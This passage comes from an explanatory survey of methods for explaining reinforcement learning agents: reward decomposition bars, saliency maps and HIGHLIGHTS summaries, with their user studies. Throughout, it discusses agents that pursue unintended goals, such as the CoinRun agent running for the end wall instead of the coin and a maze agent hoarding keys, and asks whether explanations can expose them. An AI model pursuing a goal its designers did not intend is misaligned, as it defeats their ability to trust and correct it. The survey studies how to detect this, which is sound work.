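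The result depends on how the designer grouped the rewards. If the designer had combined energy and time into "running costs", the differences would be +6, −1 and −3. Safety would then be the only critical advantage and noise the only critical drawback. The robot would make the same choices, but the explanation would no longer show that it saves energy but takes longer.

### Cliffworld and Lunar Lander

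Juozapaitis and colleagues tried the three algorithms on Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, pieces of gold and two treasures. They chose it because they could compute the bars exactly. A piece of gold is worth 10 points, the upper treasure 1 and the lower treasure 15. Reaching a treasure, a cliff or the monster ends the game. The best route goes around the cliffs to the lower treasure.

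The neural versions of drQ and drSARSA learned this route, and their final bars nearly matched the correct values. HRA's bars stayed far from the correct values, and its agent kept walking into the wall in the square directly below the treasure until time ran out.

The bars showed that HRA predicted about the same treasure reward for every action, but additional gold for the three actions that did not end the game. Its gold component had learned that the agent could still go back for the gold after bumping into the wall, and its treasure component had learned that the treasure would still be there. The agent therefore kept putting off the treasure and collected neither the treasure nor the gold.

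The gold bar correctly explained the decision, because the expected gold was what made the wall look better than the treasure. But the agent never fetched the gold, so the bar was wrong as a forecast. When an agent's estimates are wrong, the bars can explain its decision correctly and still badly mislead a reader who takes them as a forecast of what the agent will do.

Lunar Lander is a simulation in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The agent earns 100 points for a safe landing, loses 100 for a crash, and loses a little for using fuel. The standard game also gives shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning before the agent has landed. These reward staying upright, approaching the pad, slowing down and touching the ground with the craft's legs.

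The drQ and drSARSA agents landed safely and consistently. Juozapaitis and colleagues expected the danger of crashing to dominate decisions close to the ground, but the shaping rewards determined almost all of them. In a typical case near the pad, the MSX for firing the main engine instead of doing nothing consisted mainly of the rewards for velocity and distance to the pad, and the rewards for landing and crashing hardly mattered.

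The lander's score suggested that it had learned to land, as its designers wanted, but the reward bars suggested that its moment-to-moment choices followed the extra rewards they had added to help it learn. The bars could distinguish between two landers that fly in much the same way, one guided by the landing bonus and the other by the extra rewards.

However, the finding is weaker than it looks. An RDX compares taking one action now with taking another, assuming the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. If the lander can recover from one missed engine burn, it will probably land either way. The landing bonus then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, even if the agent would never have learned to land without it. So the bonus can make little difference at every step and still have a large effect on the policy. Retraining the lander without the bonus would test this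 more directly.

The bars also exposed problems in training. HRA's lander toppled over or flew out of the frame, and its bars showed higher values for doing nothing because that avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. HRA also predicted large positive values for types of reward that could only be negative, an error that a single total Q-value would have hidden. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this error to the optimizer, the routine that adjusts the network's parameters. It produced small positive values early in training, which later updates amplified.

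### What people learned from the bars

The researchers reading these charts had built the agents themselves. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested the bar charts on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. About 78% had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

In a simple strategy game built for the study, an agent had to attack one quarter of a map at each of 14 decision points. The map contained forts, tanks, towns and cities, some of them friendly. The agent earned points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its friends were damaged. It had learned six types of reward, such as "enemy fort destroyed" and "friendly fort damaged", using a decomposed form of SARSA.

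Participants first predicted which object the agent would attack and gave their reasons, and then saw what it did. One group saw only the action and the score. Of the other three groups, one also saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both. The saliency maps showed what each bar depended on. The software changed one property of the objects at a time, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, removing a tank or altering an object's health by 30%. The more the bar changed, the brighter the object appeared.

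At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct concepts.

| Comparison of description scores | Analysis of variance |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | F(1, 59) = 8.369, p = 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw bars against everyone who did not | F(1, 122) = 6.454, p = 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | F(1, 122) = 3.001, p = 0.086 |

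Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with neither. The second comparison in the table includes the group with both, so it doesn't show that bars alone are enough.

Forty-six participants mentioned that the agent tried to maximize its score, and 36 of them had seen the bars. This may not show that they understood the agent's objective, because the tutorial had described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. The same description also fits any agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value, including one that has learned to value the wrong thing. Saliency maps seemed to help participants notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying. Fifteen participants noticed this, and 10 of them had seen the maps.

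The prediction results were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over the session. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group scored 25% or less, no better than guessing among four options. At one such decision, everyone who saw only the bars predicted wrongly. The agent's own health mattered a lot in that decision, and Anderson and colleagues think participants needed the saliency maps to see that.

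In another difficult decision, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend. About 77% of participants predicted this choice incorrectly, and 68% of those who predicted it correctly had seen the bars. The bars could help because they showed that destroying a fort was worth more than destroying a tank.

More explanation sometimes made predictions worse. At three decision points, the group with both explanations predicted least accurately and the group with neither predicted best. Having both also added more time than the bars alone and the maps alone added together. Participants with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. With six bars for each of four actions and five kinds of saliency map for each bar, a single decision could involve 120 maps. The longer journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of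 Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), also describes the mental effort as disproportionately high.

Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward-decomposition bars, noticed what Anderson and colleagues call the agent's "paranoia". The agent predicted heavy losses from harming its friends even when it was attacking an enemy, though it never seemed to attack a friend when it had any alternative. The predicted losses were exaggerated because the agent was trained with SARSA. It had sometimes attacked friends at random during training, and its Q-values still included the expected losses from such accidents.

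People without AI training had therefore found a flaw in the agent's values that they could not have seen in its score. This is the best evidence that reward bars can expose something unexpected about what an agent weighs. But most of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars missed the flaw, and the bars didn't reveal its cause. One participant suggested that the agent feared a future map full of friendly forts, but the researchers had to examine the learning algorithm to find the real explanation.

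### What the name on a bar shows

If an agent chooses the action with the highest total value, the bars show the values it uses to make that choice. Adding them up for each action and picking the largest sum reproduces the agent's choice exactly. Reward decomposition therefore has the strongest claim to accuracy among the main methods, since the others estimate what influenced a decision or imitate the policy from outside.

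The label on each bar identifies the reward that the designer used to train it, but not which image feature makes the bar rise. Suppose a designer writes "coin" beside the points that the game awards for taking the coin, and the network learns to predict those points from images. If the coin always lies by the end wall, a network that responds only to the wall can predict the points perfectly. Its "coin" bar will still be tall and short at the right moments.

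The CoinRun critic is an example. "Coin" would have been the obvious name for its prediction, which followed the end of the level instead.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that moved through mazes, collecting keys and using them to open chests. Only the chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. A decomposed version of this agent would have had one bar, labeled "chests", which would have included the value of picking up a key, so the agent's apparent goal of collecting keys would have had no bar of its own.

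Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that reward decomposition doesn't show which parts of an image each Q-value depends on. They trained an agent on the Atari game Gopher, in which a farmer protects carrots by hitting a gopher and filling in its holes. The agent had a separate Q-value for each of these activities. A saliency map for the "ground" value, which concerned filling holes, highlighted the scoreboard. The score may therefore have been driving the estimate, although the label suggested that the agent was attending to the soil. Saliency maps can mislead too, so this evidence is not conclusive.

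In another example, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, trained a robot arm to pick up objects of a certain shape in a set order of colors, with separate Q-values for color and shape. In one scene, the arm chose a blue cube over a red cube. The color value was 0.557 for the blue cube and 0.017 for the red one, which explains the choice. But the shape value was 0.516 for the blue cube and 0.745 for the red one, although both objects were cubes. A Q-value predicts future reward rather than measuring how cube-like an object is, so the shape value may also reflect how likely the grasp is to succeed or what the arm will pick up next. It could also be inaccurate.

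If both CoinRun agents had learned decomposed rewards, each would have a bar labeled "coin" in the ordinary levels, and no difference in the bars' heights would show that an agent was aiming for the wall. The wall would have its own bar only if a designer had thought of rewarding the agent for reaching it.

Reward decomposition fails the two-agent test for goals that are missing from the designers' list. It does better when the list includes both candidate goals, as in Lunar Lander, where the designers rewarded landing and the hints separately. Designers often reward several things at once, and a common problem is that the agent gives one of them far more weight than they expected.

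One way to check a label is to change the weight of its reward and watch the agent. *Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each type of reward by a number that designers can adjust after training. Setting the shaping rewards to zero in a trained lander would show which of its actions depended on them. In CoinRun, the experiment would not distinguish a coin-seeker from a wall-seeker. There is only one type of reward, so setting it to zero would remove all of either agent's preferences.

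### Labels that software supplies

Some newer systems name the parts of a reward so that the designer does not have to. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the code for an agent's reward function. The model rewrites the code to return several parts instead of one number and suggests a short name for each. But the names come from the reward code and a description of the system, so two agents trained on the same reward would get the same labels even if one had learned the wrong objective.

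Lu and colleagues instead developed R-Mask, which receives only the total reward and learns to split it into parts that each depend on a small portion of the image. In Gopher, the learned masks picked out relevant objects such as the farmer and the gopher. When given only the masked images, the agent chose the same action as before about 85% of the time in Gopher and 66% in Ms. Pac-Man.

A learned part has no name, however, so the researchers checked by hand which one corresponded to the gopher. In CoinRun, someone would have to look at a part that becomes active at the end of the level and decide whether to call it "coin" or "wall". A sharply focused mask might help by covering only one of the two. That evidence would come from the image rather than the label, and it would depend on the mask being accurate.

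### Agents with a separate policy network

Agents that act from a separate policy network need a further check, because the bars show the critic's value estimates, while the actor chooses the actions. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended reward decomposition to these agents. The team, mostly from Sony AI, wanted to help engineers find out why training goes wrong.

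MacGlashan and colleagues modified soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains an actor to choose actions to which a critic assigns high value. In their version, SAC-D, the critic has one output for each type of reward. A simple implementation performed much worse than SAC. SAC keeps two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value, but taking the lower estimate separately for each type of reward made the total too low. The researchers instead used all the estimates from whichever critic had the lower total, and they added a method for reconciling conflicting updates. Across eight standard tasks, the result slightly outperformed SAC on average.

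They also realized that a tall bar need not be a reason for anything. If an agent expects 100 points for landing whichever engine it fires, the landing bar is tall but makes no difference to the choice. They therefore defined the influence of a reward type i as

I_i(s) = λ ‖∇_a Q(s, a) − ∇_a Q_¬i(s, a)‖

Here ∇_a is the direction in which a small change in the action raises the value fastest, Q_¬i is the total without type i, and λ is a step size. Because the total is a sum, the expression reduces to how steeply the value of type i changes with the action.

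Influence was useful for debugging. A simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course tended to stand still early in training. The penalty for falling had much more influence then than the reward for moving forward, which suggested that the penalty was discouraging exploration. MacGlashan and colleagues started training with the penalty at 1% of its normal weight and gradually restored it, and the robot made significantly more progress.

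In Lunar Lander experiments, the shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout training. This finding is averaged over ten training runs with a different algorithm, which makes the earlier result more credible. But influence is a local measure, so the landing bonus can have little effect on the best engine thrust at any given moment and still matter to the flight as a whole.

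The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent's inputs. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before awarding the landing bonus, and the agent's observations do not change during the wait. The agent could not tell how close the reward was, so its prediction stayed flat. The researchers added an input showing how long the craft had been still, and the predictions improved.

MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best when the actor learns from Q-values. In algorithms that improve the policy using the rewards it collected, the critic's predictions are less closely linked to the actor's choices. PPO, which trained the CoinRun agents, largely works this way. For the agent that ran through the end wall, a bar chart of the critic's estimates would have favored stopping there.

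It may be possible to tie the two networks more closely together. In *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026), the actor and the critics share a small set of coefficients to help agents adapt quickly to new tasks. This sharing keeps the critics' values consistent with the policy. An agent built this way could still behave unexpectedly on the far side of a wall, because the two networks might respond differently to unfamiliar images even with shared coefficients.

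MacGlashan and colleagues also warn against reading too much into changed weights. Each bar predicts what will happen if the agent keeps following its current policy, so the bars don't show how the agent would behave if a designer lowered the penalty for crashing and retrained it. The same caution applies to changing the weights of a trained agent, because its Q-values are still based on the behavior it learned under the old weights.

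### Robots, air combat and language models

Researchers have since moved the method from games to more practical tasks. In their 2023 robot-arm study, Lu and colleagues also covered a flying agent that looked for landing sites, with separate rewards for flat ground and for distance from crowds. They explained the agent's choice of object or place rather than its individual movements, because a movement to the left could serve several goals. A language model turned the bars into sentences and answered questions about them, but the quality of its answers is limited by the bars and labels it receives.

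*Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (Saldiran, Hasanzade et al., 2023) groups the rewards of a simulated fighter pilot into meaningful types. It presents two cases in which the bar charts could help people, including those without AI expertise, evaluate and debug the pilot's behavior. In both the robot and the air combat work, designers choose types of reward that users will recognize. This makes the charts easier to read but does not test whether the network relies on the features the names suggest.

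Kitware developed *MIXTAPE*, a military wargaming tool, with Penn State University and with funding from the US Army. It charts the types of reward agents receive over the course of a game, so users can see, for example, when a group of agents prioritizes reaching an objective over fighting enemies. The tool supports PPO and several other algorithms. When agents act from a separate policy network, the chart can show which rewards their behavior earned without showing what caused the behavior.

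*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2023) combines reward bars with selected scenes of the agent's behavior. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) adds information about when the agent expects each type of reward.

Language-model agents rarely have Q-values to display in this way. Terzolo and Sinha (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, note that the usual training methods reduce an attempt at a task, however many steps it takes, to a single number. Their method divides that number among a fixed list of subtasks before updating the model, so that training can credit the steps that mattered. The resulting scores describe how completed attempts went. The model does not compare them when it chooses its next step, so they could not serve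 the same purpose as a Q-learning agent's reward bars.

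## Saliency maps

Reward bars don't show which parts of the screen make them rise or fall. Saliency maps are meant to show this by marking the regions of the input that the agent's output is most sensitive to. Anderson and colleagues showed people these maps next to reward bars, but researchers can also make them for agents with only one type of reward, such as the CoinRun agents. Most saliency methods are applied after training and explain one decision at a time.

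### Blurring the screen patch by patch

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that later studies often use for comparison. The method blurs a small patch of a game frame, measures how much the network's output changes, and repeats this across the whole frame. Blurring is less simple than covering each patch with a gray square, but it avoids adding a color and edges that the network might react to.

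To blur the patch around pixel (i, j), the software mixes the original frame I with a blurred copy A:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The mask M is close to 1 at the center of the patch and fades to 0 around it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The center of the patch therefore comes from the blurred copy, and distant pixels stay as they were. The saliency of the patch is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

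Here π_u stands for the logits, the raw scores that the policy network converts into action probabilities. The formula squares the change in each logit, adds up the squares and halves the sum.

Suppose a Pong agent's logits for "up", "stay" and "down" are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, which gives "up" a probability of 79%. Blurring the ball changes them to 0.8, 0.9 and −0.6, and the probability of "up" falls to 43%. The logits have changed by 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the saliency is ½ × (1.44 + 0.16 + 0.16) = 0.88. Blurring an empty corner might change one logit by 0.1, for a saliency of 0.005. The map is therefore bright at the ball and dark in the corner. Because the changes are squared, the ball would be just as bright if every logit had moved by the same amount in the opposite direction.

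These agents had an actor and a critic, so the researchers made a second map from the squared change in the critic's value estimate. With frames of 80 × 80 pixels and a patch every five pixels, one map takes about 256 runs of the network.

The maps sometimes contradicted what the researchers had concluded from watching the agents play. Their Pong agent beat its computer opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. The agent seemed to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top. But before the shot, the map was bright at the agent's own paddle and almost nowhere else, not even at the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent, though they didn't test this by changing the opponent.

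"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" (Greydanus et al., 2018) reports a controlled test of whether saliency maps can expose an agent that relies on the wrong information. The researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move that a strong expert agent was most likely to make. One set of agents learned to predict the expert's moves from these frames. A control set learned from frames in which the hint pixels had random values. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two sets apart by watching them play. The maps differed clearly in all three games tested, because only the first set depended on the hints.

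Thirty-one students then compared two of the Breakout agents. When shown ordinary video, 35.5% judged the control agent's strategy more robust, and 58.1% did when shown saliency maps. After seeing the maps, 67.7% also identified the hint pixels as the other agent's main source of information.

This experiment resembles the two-agent test, since the agents behaved alike and the maps distinguished them without any change to the game. However, all the agents had learned to copy the same expert. They differed in where they got their information, which is easier to see in a map than a difference in aims. Attention to the hint pixels is also easy to recognize as suspicious, because a Breakout player has no legitimate reason to look at them.

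Gradient-based maps use derivatives instead of blurring. For an output f and a pixel x_i, the saliency is ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets brighter. One backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel, so these maps need much less computation. They are often hard to read, because the pixel changes that affect the output most may produce images that could never appear in the game. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such gradients during training. It keeps the pixels that most affect the value estimate and masks the others, to help the network learn which parts of a scene matter.

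### Separating the chosen action from everything else

A change to the input can affect the output without having much to do with the chosen action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish uses a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop, and White's queen plays no part in it. But removing White's queen makes every white move worse, so earlier methods mark it as important. They can also mark a black pawn as important because removing it makes some other move more attractive.

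Puri and colleagues designed Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA) to filter out both kinds of effect. To score a piece, it compares the original position s with the position s′ in which the piece is missing:

1. Convert the Q-values of the legal moves into shares that add up to 1, using P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b).
2. Calculate how much of its share the chosen move â loses: Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).
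3. Leave out the chosen move and calculate the shares of the remaining moves in both positions. Measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if the shares are identical, and set K = 1 / (1 + D).
4. Combine the two numbers into the saliency S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp). This is their harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low.

In a made-up example, the chosen move has a Q-value of 2 and the only alternatives have Q-values of 1 and 0.

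| Piece removed | New Q-values | Drop in chosen move's Q-value | Δp | K | SARFA saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

An earlier method uses only the drop in the chosen move's Q-value, so it would mark the queen, whereas SARFA gives the queen a score of 0. SARFA is less successful with the pawn, because its correction for other moves lowers the pawn's score only from 0.59 to 0.48. However, the pawn arguably belongs in the explanation, since the agent would have preferred another move without the pawn.

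Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 experienced players. The players solved 56.67% of the puzzles without a map and 72.41% with SARFA maps. They did worse than with no map when given maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method (40.84%) or maps based on the drop in Q-value (24.60%). The study shows that SARFA picks out pieces that help people find a good move. The players already knew the chess program's objective, so they did not have to work it out.

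### Turning readings of a map into experiments

Researchers have used saliency maps to support detailed claims about what agents are doing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took the bright regions to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behavior. Only three of the 46 claims came with further experimental evidence. One group wrote that an agent in a submarine game had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Another wrote that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" because its map brightened at the mileage counter shortly before the agent reached a target. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove a claim about "misunderstanding."

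Atrey and colleagues proposed stating each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behavior. A researcher can then change the game in a way that should leave the representation intact and check whether the saliency stays with the objects. The team did this with Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games that lets researchers set the game's underlying state. Unlike a blurred frame, the resulting picture follows the game's own rules for drawing the screen.

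Atrey and colleagues first studied Breakout, where strong agents dig a tunnel through the bricks so the ball can bounce around behind them. The saliency map was bright at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. To test this, they shifted the bricks sideways and mirrored the scene. The tunnel was less salient when farther left and more salient when farther right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. The experiment rules out the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they appear, though the agent might still aim at them where it usually digs them.

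In the second study, Atrey and colleagues returned to Amidar, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player. This suggested that the agent might be using the score to keep its place in a memorized route. They froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, repeatedly reset it to zero or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to normal. For object-based maps, changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27).

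The map correctly showed that the agent depended on the scoreboard, which is strange for a player. It didn't show how the agent used the score or which changes would do the most harm. Researchers at the same university had altered the board and found that another Amidar agent relied on memorized situations.

In the third study, enemies in Amidar seemed to become brighter on the saliency maps as they approached the player, as if the agent were watching for danger. Measurements over 1,000 frames didn't support this for object-based maps, but maps made by blurring showed a weak negative correlation between distance and brightness for all five enemies (r between −0.19 and −0.32). When the researchers moved the enemies, the effect disappeared for four of the five. So even people who know the game well can see patterns in the maps that are weak or absent in the data.

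Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are an exploratory tool and that explanations based on them need other evidence.

### Do the maps reflect what the network learned?

A map might be wrong even about which regions the network is sensitive to. One sanity check, first used on image classifiers, replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the output. If the map depends on what the network learned, it should change a lot.

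*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied this check to five methods, using Deep Q-Networks for four Atari games and 1,000 states from each game. Most of the maps changed as they should. But the method of Greydanus and colleagues gave similar maps after the output layer was randomized, although that layer has the greatest influence on the decision. This happened because the method's formula adds up changes across all the actions. When Huber and colleagues counted only changes to the chosen action's value, the maps depended much more on the learned parameters.

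Passing this check does not show that a map marks the right pixels. According to Cheng and colleagues, researchers usually measure fidelity by removing the features that an explanation marks as critical and seeing how far the agent's performance falls. Huber and colleagues instead hid the whole frame and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient, while recording the network's output for the action it had originally chosen. They scored the Q-value, which largely reflects how good the situation is, separately from the advantage, which compares the chosen action with the others.

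SARFA did best on the advantage in three of the four games when the hidden pixels were black. In Pac-Man it scored 1.70, compared with 0.15 for Greydanus and colleagues' method and 0.06 for a random map. When the hidden pixels had random values instead, SARFA scored −0.74 and the random map −0.22. No method did well in every version of the test, so conclusions about fidelity can depend on how a researcher hides the pixels.

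None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined highlighted the on-screen score, though all the other methods regularly did. The score shows how well the game is going but gives little reason to move left instead of right. A map that isolates reasons for an action can therefore leave out signs of success, which a map of the value estimate includes along with anything else that happens to predict reward.

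### Measuring saliency object by object

More recent work tries to rely less on a viewer's impression of the maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) adds up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, such as a ball or a paddle, and averages the result over a fixed set of frames. It mainly uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the neurons that contributed to it and works backward to the pixels. It also repeats the main analyses with other saliency methods and tests the results against the agents' behavior.

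In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN or a variant of it, but only about 20% in agents trained with PPO or A2C. Changing the color of the bricks made the DQN-based agents fail almost completely but hardly affected the PPO and A2C agents. Changes to the score display and a wall, which were not salient, had no measurable effect on any agent. Here the maps predicted a weakness that the agents' scores had not revealed.

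An experiment by Beylier and colleagues comes closer to the question of objectives. They built two versions of Pong that looked the same and had a second ball. Hitting the second ball earned a reward in one version and nothing in the other. Saliency profiles of 50 agents from each version separated almost completely (R = 0.97, where 1 is complete separation). The researchers then gave 20 agents of each kind 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colors. Agents trained with the unrewarded ball still gave it some saliency and sometimes went after it.

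This is good evidence that saliency can reflect what an agent pursues. But the researchers had chosen both rewards, had dozens of agents to compare and had decided in advance which objects to measure. They also needed the choice test to establish that the agent went after the salient ball. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that predefined objects can bias the analysis and hide relations such as distance and speed.

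In their third experiment, a simulated arm pressed colored buttons that never moved. The agent relied heavily on its sense of the arm's position. Saliency on the buttons was significantly higher for agents trained with moving buttons. As with the coin in CoinRun, the buttons' fixed positions had allowed the original agents to succeed without looking for them.

*ReShap* (2026) extends feature attribution to policies with many possible actions, estimating how much each feature of the state contributes to the policy's output. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) instead applies interpretability methods to reward functions that are trained networks. This could expose a faulty training reward, but the reward in CoinRun was correct.

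### What a bright coin would mean

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues made detailed saliency maps of a CoinRun agent trained with PPO for about 2 billion time steps. They used integrated gradients, which add up the gradients as the activity in one layer of the network rises from zero to its actual level. The resulting contributions can be positive or negative, and together they account for the critic's value estimate relative to a baseline. A positive contribution is "good news" about the chance of collecting the coin. Coins were usually good news and enemies bad news.

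Hilton and colleagues checked their interpretation of the saliency maps by editing the network. After they removed the feature that seemed to detect buzzsaws, the agent failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, and its other failures hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The agent therefore used the feature they had found with the maps, but the network had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

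The maps were also much harder to interpret for agents with less varied training. Two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of an agent's features interpretable when it had trained on 100 levels, compared with 70% to 96% when it had trained on 100,000. This problem may be severe in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which compares saliency maps for five kinds of CoinRun agent that each trained on only ten levels.

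Someone who saw the coin marked as good news could easily conclude that Hilton and colleagues' agent was seeking it. Koch and colleagues later ran the same network in levels with the coin moved, and it ignored the coin, as their own agents had. In their maps of such levels, the coin was generally no longer marked as good news, although they used a slightly different version of the game.

Hilton and colleagues had described how a map can mislead in this way. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Its predictions in ordinary levels would be the same either way, but the map would show the wall raising the estimate in the first case and lowering it in the second.

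Blurring can fail in a different way if either the coin or the wall alone is enough for the network to recognize the end of the level. Blurring one object leaves the other visible, so the output barely changes and both objects look unimportant.

Even a map that accurately shows the agent's sensitivity to the coin would not identify its objective. Agents that seek the coin and agents that avoid it are both sensitive to it, and a squared saliency score doesn't distinguish them. An agent heading for the wall might also use the coin as a landmark. A signed map showing that the coin raises the value estimate makes avoidance less likely, but a landmark beside the reward would also raise the estimate. The coin may also attract the agent weakly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* finds that agents trained on ordinary levels missed the moved coin somewhat less often than an agent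 that completely ignored it would have. If the actor has only learned to keep moving right, there is no object on the screen that a map could highlight as its aim.

In the two-agent test, the coin-seeker and the wall-seeker might well produce different saliency maps in ordinary levels. Tracing that difference to their objectives would require large groups of agents with known rewards, like Beylier and colleagues', or an experiment that separates the coin from the wall.

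Defenders of saliency maps reply that a map can still suggest which experiment to run. Greydanus and colleagues used maps to investigate why their Ms. Pac-Man agents played badly. The maps were bright along the corridors and dark at the ghosts, so the researchers looked at the reward and found that the agents received no penalty when a ghost caught them. Beylier and colleagues similarly argue that maps are informative when researchers use them for narrow questions and check the answers against behavior.

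Maps work best for this purpose when the misleading cue looks out of place, like the hint pixels. The end wall in CoinRun is harder to recognize as a misleading cue because a competent player has good reason to notice walls. Hilton and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that coins and walls appeared together, but they used this to explain why some contributions had unexpected signs. Koch and colleagues published the experiment with the moved coin the following year.

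## Strategy summaries and readable copies of a policy

A saliency map covers one frame, but a game can last thousands. People who want to know how an agent behaves in general need a global explanation. One option is a strategy summary, a short selection of states or clips meant to convey the whole policy. Another is a surrogate policy, a simpler and more readable model such as a decision tree, trained to copy the agent's choices.

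### Picking the moments that matter

Most of what an agent does is uninteresting, like a self-driving car's hour in a traffic jam. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm that picks out the important moments, much as sports scouts compile clips of a player. A state is important if a bad choice there would cost a lot of future reward:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

In the four-square corridor with γ = 0.9, stepping right from C is worth 10 and stepping left is worth 8.1, so C has an importance of 1.9. The importance of A is only 0.81, so a one-clip summary would show the agent taking the coin.

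HIGHLIGHTS lets the agent play a number of games and handles each state as follows:

1. Calculate the state's importance from the agent's own Q-values.
2. Add the state to the summary if there is room. If the summary is full, add it only if it is more important than the least important state there, which it replaces.
3. Save the frames just before and after the state, so that viewers can see the context.
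4. Skip the next few dozen states, so that clips do not overlap.

The summary can still fill up with near-duplicates. Suppose a Pac-Man agent meets four situations in this order, and the summary has room for two clips:

| Situation | Best Q-value | Worst Q-value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Ghost close behind, left side of the maze | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Power pellet within reach | 90 | 60 | 30 |
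| Ghost close behind, right side of the maze | 70 | 12 | 58 |

The basic algorithm keeps the two ghost chases, because the second chase replaces the pellet. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary, so the second chase replaces the first and the pellet stays.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched five clips each of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose which agent would play on their behalf. They earned a bonus for picking the better agent.

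In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. The opening clips misled people even about the easiest pair, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice for the hardest pair were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version.

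Participants' confidence often did not match their accuracy. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary do not realize what it leaves out.

These agents had all trained on the same reward, so participants were judging skill. The choice of clips also depends on the agent's own estimates, which may not rate a dangerous moment as important if the agent is badly trained.

### Critical states

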